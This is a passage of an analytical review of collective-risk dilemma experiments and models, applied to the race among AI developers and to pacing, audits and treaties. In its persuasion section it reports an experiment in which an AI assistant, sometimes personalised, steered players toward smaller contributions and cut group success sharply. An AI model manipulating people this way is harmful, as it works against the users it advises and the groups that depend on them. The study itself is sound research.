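In *Gunning for efficiency with third party enforcement in threshold public goods*, Andreoni and Gee (2014) gave groups a third-party enforcer and varied which equilibria the fines ruled out. When the fines removed only the inefficient ones, members still had to settle who would contribute what, and the improvement was small and not statistically significant. When the fines left a single way of reaching the threshold, all participants chose it after one round. The basic model doesn't capture the problem of dividing up contributions because it makes them all the same size. Where contributions can vary, fines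 must be large enough and also based on an agreed standard for what each member should contribute.

### Whether people pay for punishment

In the Chinese experiment, the experimenters decided when to punish, and everyone had to share the cost. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a fine but not second-order free-riding, which in the models undermines institutions that members fund voluntarily.

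In *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022) let participants in half of 128 six-person groups punish one another. The groups were made up of Germans, Russians or both. Each player received 60 tokens in each of ten periods and could put up to 50 into a common fund. In the groups with punishment, players could spend the other 10 on reducing the savings of members they chose. Each token in the fund lowered the probability of disaster by the same amount, until it reached zero at 2,100 tokens. A disaster took 75% of each player's savings.

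Players who cared only about their own earnings would neither contribute nor punish. In practice, groups avoided the loss with an average probability of 70%, which was 18% lower without sanctions than with them. Players spent only 7% of what they had available for punishment. Much of this spending came in the last period, when it could no longer change anyone's behaviour, which suggests that some people punish for reasons other than future gain.

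Groups with sanctions nevertheless earned less, probably because of the cost of punishing and being punished. Contributing more hardly changed expected earnings by itself. Under the payoff rule, a risk-neutral group does best with a 69% chance of avoiding the loss, but a group at 62% and one at 78% would have almost the same expected earnings before sanctions.

Sanctions raised cooperation significantly in all-German groups but not in all-Russian groups, where members more often punished people for contributing. In mixed groups with sanctions, Russians contributed about as much as Germans. The punisher models don't include this antisocial punishment, since their institutions fine only defectors.

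The 2012 experiment by Traulsen and colleagues is closer to those models because players paid for punishment before knowing whether anyone would defect. In a public goods game without a threshold, players in groups of five could contribute €0.50 and pay another €0.50 for an enforcer. Each payment for the enforcer raised the fine for every defector by €1. In groups that had no other way to punish, few players paid for the enforcer when contributors who didn't pay for it faced no fine.

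After round ten, the experimenters extended the fine to these contributors. In the eight groups that could choose between an enforcer and punishing others themselves, most members then paid for the enforcer in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. The incentive was strong, since refusing cost €1 and paying only €0.50 if even one other member paid. Every group got the new rule at the same point in the game, so experience may have contributed to the change, but the change was in the direction the models predict.

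This stability cost players about half of what they could have earned. Each player would earn €1.05 per round if everyone contributed and nobody paid for enforcement, but only €0.55 if everyone also paid for the enforcer. Groups with only this kind of punishment earned about €0.51. The tax was as large as the contribution, whereas in the punisher model of Vasconcelos and colleagues it was less than a third of the contribution. The institution needed no more than one supporter to exist, so the experiment did not test whether people will pay before a larger quorum is reached.

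### Penalties and rewards for whole groups

Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested the claim that local sanctions help. Groups of nine students with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €180, and a group that failed had a 90% chance of losing its savings. Some groups were undivided, while others consisted of three subgroups with a goal of €60 each. In one condition, a subgroup that came close to its goal earned a reward of up to €8 per member, even if the whole group failed. In another, a subgroup could vote to fine a different subgroup €2 per member, which cost each of its own members €0.50.

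Their counts of €2 and €4 payments imply roughly these totals:

| Arrangement | Number of groups | Average contributed |
|---|---|---|
| One group of nine | 10 | €173 |
| Three subgroups | 10 | €178 |
| Three subgroups with rewards | 12 | €186 |
| Three subgroups with fines | 12 | €176 |

Groups divided into subgroups with rewards gave significantly more than undivided groups. Milinski and Marotzke credit the combination of subgroups and rewards, but that comparison changes both at once. The totals suggest that dividing the group accounts for some of the difference. The rewards were large near the goal, because a player whose €2 took the subgroup from €58 to €60 received another €4 for certain. The result fits the earlier argument that small groups can help with a shared danger if they also have something of their own to gain.

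Subgroups imposed fines about nine times per game, but the fines had no significant effect on total contributions. A fine applied to everyone in the subgroup, including those who had paid their share, so it created no direct payoff gap between contributors and free-riders. Members who had paid €2 when their subgroup was first fined gave an average of €1.97 per round afterwards, compared with €2.37 for similar players in groups without fines.

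Milinski and Marotzke say that the result contradicts the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, but they also note that, unlike in the experiment, subgroups in the model avert their own disasters and institutions fine individual defectors. The experiment also had no global institution. It is good evidence against collective punishment, but weak evidence about local institutions that can identify who failed to contribute.

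Automatic penalties for a whole group had a similarly weak effect in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, by Milinski and Innocenti. Thirty groups of six played under each of three conditions, with a 90% risk at the end. In two conditions, every member lost money when the group missed an interim target, either £1 each time or an amount that rose from £1 to £16. Contributions rose before each interim deadline and fell afterwards, and groups with penalties reached the final target about as often as groups without them. Free-riders often relied on others to make up the shortfall.

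### When an AI tells people what to give

A message can change what players expect or care about without changing their payoffs. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* with 1,283 people in 307 games, usually in groups of five. In each of five rounds, each player received 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per member. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose their remaining tokens from that round.

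Some players saw a fixed message in favour of contributing. Others made an initial choice, talked to an AI assistant that encouraged either higher or lower contributions, and then made a final choice. In the personalised versions, the assistant adapted its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about how they preferred to divide money with others.

| Condition | Rounds in which the group succeeded, out of 5 | Average contribution |
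|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The cooperative assistant had its clearest effect in the first round, while the selfish one kept contributions down throughout. The personalised selfish assistant lowered the average contribution by only 14%, but successful rounds fell by 46% because groups normally gave only slightly more than the threshold required.

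Møller and colleagues suggest that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. But the selfish assistant typically recommended a larger change (giving two or three tokens less) than the cooperative one (giving one token more). Groups without messages already succeeded in three-quarters of rounds, which left less room for improvement than for harm. Because the assistants messaged players in every round, the experiment doesn't show how long either effect would last once the messages stopped.

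### How language models respond to risk and partners

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had language models play the game. The rules followed the 2008 experiment, with units in place of euros, but the risk ranged from 0% to 100%. A group of risk-neutral players does best by giving nothing when the risk is below 50%, and an average of exactly 20 units each when it is higher.

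When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive risk. Grok 4.20 usually gave far more. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and contributing could help nobody. Huynh and colleagues then reworded the prompt in neutral language and stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered:

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
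|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving the fair share at high risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT barely changed their contributions, even though in separate questions they mostly identified the more profitable of two strategies and changed their answers with the risk. The models' failure to adjust their contributions was therefore not always due to a lack of understanding. The students in the 2008 experiment responded to the risk much more strongly.

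The models responded to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. In groups with five scripted players who never contributed, they could not reach the target, yet every model gave something. Claude, Gemini and GPT gave almost nothing more once it was clear from the history that the group could not succeed. Qwen and Grok each gave another 11 or 12 units after that point.

In mixed groups, one unreliable member could make the whole group miss its target. Gemini almost always contributed exactly 2 units per round, and groups of six Geminis never missed the target. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen joined five Geminis, only 11 of 30 games succeeded. If everyone contributes exactly a fair share, every contribution is needed to reach the target. That gives a rational player a reason to contribute, but the group has no reserve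 to cover a member who doesn't.

Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large numbers. The versions of Qwen and Grok did not use extended reasoning, and stronger models may calculate better. If an agent's play does not respond to the stakes, a modest reward or fine may not change it either. The incentive could still work if users switch to models that earn more.

### What imitation does to populations of models

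The evolutionary models describe this kind of switching. Huynh and colleagues used the average payoffs from their games to calculate which language models would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which tended to give less than the others in its group. At a risk of 90%, the resulting mix of models would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model were equally common.

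In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation instead favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The change appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents. This agrees with the earlier result that imitators defect when the group is the whole population (N = Z). Part of the agreement follows from the game's rules, because whoever gives less in a group has the higher expected payoff unless everyone is certain to lose everything if the group fails. The outcome in the larger population depended on how the models played, and it changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidates.

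Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a 20-round game, using either "collective" instructions, such as to be altruistic, or "selfish" ones. Users in a simulated population of 512 then copied the model and instruction type of those who earned more. In each round, contributing cost 1, and everyone received 2 if at least half of the group contributed. A group that fell short missed this benefit but faced no random disaster.

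| Group size | Users with collective instructions | Welfare, from worst (0%) to best (100%) | Welfare if everyone always defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The last column, which follows from the payoffs, shows that at 23% the groups of 64 did about as badly as if nobody had ever contributed. This fits the prediction for large groups that need half of their members to contribute.

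The groups of four did better than the basic model predicts. Contributing costs half of what reaching the threshold is worth to a player, so cooperation can spread only if the pivotal probability exceeds 0.5. In groups of four that need two contributors, that probability never exceeds 0.44. Unlike players in the basic model, the strategies in this study could respond to how many others had contributed in the previous round. This probably helped small groups, where one player's choice is easier for the others to notice. Even strategies written under selfish instructions sometimes contributed.

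### The comparisons still missing

None of these experiments compares a local sanctioning institution with a global one. A fair test would let players fund fines for individual defectors, either within their own group or across all groups. It would also have to vary the quorum separately, because the advantage of local institutions in the models depends heavily on one supporter being enough to meet it. In half of the sessions, each group could face its own disaster, and in the other half all groups could face a single shared one, since different institutions do better in the models in the two cases.

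The switch from rewards to fines is also untested in these threshold games. The experiment by Dong, Zhang and Tao described earlier combined rewards and fines but had no threshold. A direct test would give three sets of groups the same budget. One set would spend it on rewards, another on fines, and the third on rewards until half of the members contribute and on fines after that.

People may be poor subjects for part of this test because in most experiments they begin by contributing a moderate amount, whereas rewards are predicted to have their largest advantage when almost nobody contributes. Experimenters could start a population of language models with contributions close to zero by choosing its prompts or scripting most of its members. The two studies from 2026 already have much of the necessary setup, but neither includes a reward or a fine.

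## Whether the results carry over to a few AI developers

A handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems, and some of their leaders describe a situation that resembles a collective-risk dilemma. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of these companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He also wrote that commercial incentives could worsen those risks through a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

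AI developers seem to face a collective-risk dilemma. Testing a model for longer, or giving more computing power to safety research, costs a developer time and money. Losing control of a powerful AI system could harm every developer, including the careful ones, so each has a reason to leave these precautions to others. There are also few developers, and the basic model predicts the most cooperation in small groups. If three of five developers had to be cautious, caution cost 0.1, and the actual risk r was 0.5, cooperation would settle at 76% from any starting level above 24%. At 76%, enough developers would be cautious 91% of the time.

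This calculation makes four assumptions that are doubtful for AI. It assumes that the caution of most developers is enough, that nobody gives up a prize by holding back, that developers copy whoever does best, and that they get many chances to learn from failure.

### When one reckless developer is enough

A dyke can hold even if some neighbours don't help to build it, but one developer's dangerous system could cause a disaster however careful the others were. The threshold M then equals the group size N. A contribution is decisive only if all N − 1 others contribute, so the pivotal probability and the coordination barrier are

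$$\Gamma(x) = x^{N-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = \left(\frac{c}{r}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

Γ now rises all the way to x = 1, so cooperation that passes the barrier keeps growing until everyone contributes. Full cooperation is stable whenever r is greater than c, because a lone defector would save c and lose r on average. For c/r = 0.2:

| Developers | Barrier | Barrier if an incentive covers half the cost | Chance that all are cautious if each is with probability 0.9 |
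|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 35% |

The barrier describes groups that form at random in a large population. Five developers who face one disaster are the whole population (N = Z), and imitators in that position defect however high the risk is. For developers who think about consequences, x is instead the probability that each of the others will be cautious. Caution is the better choice if the chance that all the others are cautious exceeds c/r, here 20%, however many others there are. With two others, each must be at least 45% likely to be cautious, and with four, at least 67%.

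An agreement that binds its members only if all N developers join would remove this barrier whenever r is greater than c, as the participation minimum described earlier did. But it would give each developer a veto, including one that thinks the risk is negligible, and a new company could undo the agreement.

It isn't obvious that one reckless developer makes everyone else's caution useless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each add their own hazard to a shared total. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. The labs' chances of avoiding a catastrophe multiply, and holding the other labs' speeds fixed, Gan's figures imply:

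| Labs that slow down | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 39% |
| All three | 6% |

Restraint by the first lab lowers the probability, which it would not do if M equalled N, but restraint by the third lab lowers it more than twice as much. When Gan lets the other two labs respond to one lab's restraint, they also slow down somewhat, and the probability falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction from a common rule.

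Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the 75% comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. "Slowing down" also means a drastic cut here, from 50% of the labs' computing power for capability research to 0.06%. The period still lasts only 69 months instead of 18, because in the model the labs' computing power doubles every six months.

### A prize for coming first

In the climate models, a cooperator gives up a fixed part of the endowment. A cautious AI developer may also give up the chance to lead the market, and a cautious state may give up the chance to gain a military advantage.

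*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that either develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting risk. One of them will be first to build an AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks, and being first is worth an extra G. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the one that keeps a normal pace is first with probability y. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss L from disasters.

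Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected gain from the prize by (½ − y)G, whatever its rival does. It adds the expected loss L only if the rival is cautious, because a rival that accelerates already causes that loss. This is a collective-risk dilemma with M = N = 2, in which a cautious country gives up (½ − y)G and reaching the threshold is worth L. If G is 10 and y is 0.2, a cautious country gives up 3. If L is 2, accelerating is always better for each country, although both would gain if neither did it, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is 4, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and a country should be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to be.

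Writers disagree about which of these games developers are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post with that title, compares the value of winning with the harm of losing control. If neither side builds a superhuman AI, nothing changes. A side that builds one alone wins unless it loses control, so holding back is better when the probability of losing control exceeds

$$\frac{\text{value of winning}}{\text{value of winning} + \text{harm of losing control}}.$$

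The limit is 50% if the harm is as large as the prize, but only 10% if the harm is nine times as large. The post concludes that a treaty would need verification and mutual assurance more than enforcement. It also quotes an opposing argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected any such agreement to be unstable because breaking out of it would be so tempting. He pointed to the record of treaties on climate change, which seemed a much easier problem.

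Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race between states a trust dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) instead starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

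Much of this dispute is about how large the prize and the danger are, and studying games can't settle that. The answer can also differ between developers. A developer that believes it can control its own system but that its rivals can't control theirs may see a prisoner's dilemma where an outsider sees a problem of trust.

A developer that slows down alone loses ground in the contest for the prize, but if all developers slow down equally, none of them does. In Gan's model, under a rule that binds all three labs, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize and 0.5 from the lab ignoring the danger to the others.

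The contest explains a large share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, partly because Gan chose the contest's strength so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is less than half, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

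The probability of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that when all labs have the same research share, the danger doesn't depend on how many labs there are, so the increase comes entirely from faster research.

### When developers copy one another

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies the kind of evolutionary model used in the climate literature to an AI race. Two developers must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. A safe developer spends resources on precautions at every step. An unsafe developer skips them and works v times as fast, but has a probability r of losing everything it has gained.

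If the race is short, the prize matters far more than any income along the way. Measured in units of the prize per step, the payoffs are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − r)v | (1 − r)v/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/v. Imitation favours safety only if a safe developer earns more on average than an unsafe one when safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

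Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, because both developers would gain from safety but unsafe development spreads. Regulation helps in this zone. Above 0.78 it is unnecessary, since developers are safe anyway. Below 0.33, in the "innovation zone", it lowers welfare by slowing a race that benefits the developers. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where regulation is unnecessary disappears, because it is more likely that at least one developer will be unsafe and win. When the prize is far off, the ordinary income from each step matters more, and encouraging developers to take risks can even be the better policy in the model.

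Even when a race is a coordination game, developers may not end up choosing safety. Mutual safety is an equilibrium once r exceeds 1 − 1/(2v), or 0.67 in the example. But when r is between 0.67 and 0.78, a population of imitators still ends up racing, even though two safe developers would have no reason to change.

Welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, so the zone where racing is desirable can include a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster also harmed the public, the case against regulation in that zone would be much weaker.

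In the main version, also, only the unsafe developer suffers the setback. Han and colleagues report that sharing it among the developers doesn't change the results. This makes sense in a short race, because a safe developer who is losing has almost nothing left to lose. But a disaster could destroy real developers' businesses and their staff's lives. If a shared disaster would also take away an income as large as the whole prize per step, mutual safety would become an equilibrium at a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.67.

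In Han and colleagues' later model of voluntary commitments, two developers can promise to be safe before the race begins. If one breaks the promise, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that punishes the other also loses some speed. Developers who refuse to commit face no sanction.

Punishing all unsafe development was harmful when the risk was low, because it suppressed racing that benefited both developers. With commitments, developers who raced openly took over at low risk, and safe development became common in the dilemma zone. Refusing to commit doesn't help a racer in that zone, because committed developers also drop their precautions when a rival refuses. A regulator using commitments would not need to know how large the risk is.

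When a disaster would be shared, the same freedom to refuse is a serious weakness. A developer that underestimates the danger can race without penalty, and the others respond by racing too. If one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, the others' racing does little to deter that developer once it has refused, and may add to the danger.

### When developers plan ahead

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that evolutionary models of this kind leave out strategic choice. They add that such models rely on a kind of natural selection to remove unsafe developers, whereas real failures also hurt everyone else. Han and colleagues did examine shared losses, so the second objection is somewhat unfair. The first is right, and it matters more with five companies than with a large population, because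 a company with few rivals can predict how a particular one will respond and can hold back now to avoid a race later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when such foresight is enough. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from zero to a top speed of one. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate d with its rival's.

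The result is easiest to see if the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms slow from top speed to the speed of safety, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(a − d), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of its own. Holding back together is therefore better than racing together if

$$\lambda > (1-g)(a-d).$$

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)a instead. If λ is greater than even this amount, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while, whatever its rival does. With a = 2, d = 1 and g = ½, the outcomes are:

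| Hazard λ | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race; they cannot stay at the level of safety |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race, or both hold back |
| Above 1 | Hold back; racing in all circumstances is not an equilibrium |

When the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an equivalent constant value, and the same limits apply. Firms have more reason to hold back when safety progresses faster and when they are more patient.

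In the middle range, the firms face another coordination problem. Both prefer to hold back, but a leader that slows down alone gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader waits at the level of safety until the other firm catches up, and then both advance together. If safety is too far behind at the start, the leader may keep racing even when cooperation would otherwise be possible.

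This model has a range in which all-out racing is not an equilibrium, unlike the case M = N. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader can remove it for a time by slowing down, even if no one else does. A reckless developer that is far behind causes no danger until it catches up.

The "low" hazard in the first row of the table can be misleading, however, because firms there race forever and the hazard never goes away, so a disaster eventually becomes certain. They accept this because they discount later profits and ignore the harm to other people. Self-interest may therefore make firms cautious when the danger is large and immediate, as in the other rows, but it gives little protection against a smaller danger that lasts for decades.

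Secrecy makes holding back harder. If a firm's progress is visible only when it releases a model, it can secretly speed up and gain a lead before its rival can respond. In the highest range of hazard, firms can hold back however long it takes to detect a rival's progress, but in the middle range they can do so only if the delay is short. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest workable delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

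The model has only two firms, and neither can speed up progress on safety. With more firms, each would have more rivals to watch, so the two-firm result may be too optimistic for five firms.

### When there may be no second try

Players in the basic model respond only to past losses, which does not help if the first disaster is irreversible. If developers missed the threshold once a year, with a 10% risk of such a disaster each time, they would have a 35% chance of avoiding one for ten years. They would therefore have to act on evidence of danger before a disaster.

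That evidence may not persuade a rival. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs, each with a private warning system, that must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence. Because both fear losing their position, they wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings don't trigger joint action. If they share only their most alarming evidence, each also suspects the other of exaggerating to slow it down. Warnings are most credible when the rival could almost verify the evidence for itself.

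Low perceived risk is a harder problem between two AI labs than in a climate model, because a competitor's warning can be a tactic. An independent evaluator with access to both labs could help if both trust it. A published warning is less useful if rivals cannot check it.

A limited disaster would be more convincing than a warning, but it might not change behaviour either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that such a "warning shot" would have little effect on a winner-takes-all race unless it led to new liability rules or agreements to share the winnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a greater hazard makes holding back easier. The difference makes sense because a greater danger adds little reason to slow down if losing the race already means losing nearly everything, but a lot if both firms have profits to protect.

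Both views imply that reducing the gap between winner and loser would help. In the two-country example, accelerating was worth 3 and the expected loss was 2. If the countries agreed to transfer enough of the prize to shrink G from 10 to 6, the gain from accelerating would fall to 1.8, less than the expected loss. Mutual caution would then become an equilibrium, although each country would still need some confidence in the other.

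### What this means for quorums, fines, rewards and scale

**Quorums.** Earlier results favoured institutions that can start with few supporters. That still makes sense for AI, but an institution may have to cover more developers than it needs to get started. For example, three of five companies could pay for shared evaluators, but if one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster, the rules have to apply to all five.

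The White House Accord on Super Intelligence illustrates the difference. Gan reports that six AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026 and agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In terms of the punisher model, its members pay for an institution that can't fine anyone. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each lab's gain from speeding up unchanged. A September 2026 letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls for a pacing framework that is closer to a common rule, which all leading labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify.

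Audits might still reduce risk by raising spending on safety, but faster racing would offset part of the benefit. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the labs also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the probability to 4%.

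When developers compete for a prize, the fine needed to deter them from accelerating grows with what they could win. In the example with an expected loss of 2, a fine above 1 makes mutual caution an equilibrium, but only a fine above 3 makes caution the best choice whatever the rival does. The lower threshold corresponds to the requirement for sustaining cooperation in the climate game, and the higher one to the requirement for starting it. An ordinary fine may be trivial to a company that expects to dominate a huge market.

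Delaying a developer's release or restricting its further training would take away the advantage it broke the rule to get. The sanction in Han and colleagues' commitment model works this way by reducing speed. The penalty has to come early enough, because it won't deter a company that expects to win before anyone can impose it.

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with some of these elements. It calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. By the logic of Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators could make secret racing less attractive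 if rivals learn of their findings. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervision works in banking because the government backs it with serious penalties. Without such penalties, observation is enough only if developers already want to hold back when others do.

Paying cautious developers is least promising when every developer must cooperate. An institution would then have to split its budget among nearly all of them, whereas it could spend the whole budget on fining a single holdout. A holdout that knew the others needed its cooperation could also demand a much larger payment. Rewards might still help get the first few developers to cooperate, as in the climate models, but the institution would then have to switch to penalties.

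Stafford and Trager describe a reward that does not require a subsidy. The leader in a technology race shares some discoveries with a laggard, which gives up the most dangerous research in return. Payments would often fail, because a laggard could take a single payment and continue racing, and a leader could stop regular payments once it was far enough ahead. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Their historical model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states receive help with civilian nuclear energy and agree not to seek nuclear weapons. When the stakes are high, the bargain can fail if the gap between leader and laggard is too small or too large.

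Gan considers an extreme form of sharing in which all labs publish their capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals would see whatever was published. The model also counts only the danger of AI systems that escape control, not the harm malicious users might do with published methods.

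**Scale.** Institutions with a wide reach have an advantage when a disaster would be shared, as in the comparison of local and global institutions. A national law can stop domestic companies from racing one another but does not bind foreign developers. It could still make an international agreement easier. If five developers must all be cautious and decide separately, the barrier is 0.67 when c/r is 0.2. If two governments can each bind the developers in their own country, only two parties have to trust each other, and the barrier falls to 0.20. This requires that the governments can enforce their rules and face a similar ratio of cost to risk, and a military rivalry could easily change that ratio.

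National rules also avoid the antitrust risk of agreements among companies. Competitors that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A national rule would not depend on an agreement among rivals, and it could cover a company that refused to join one.
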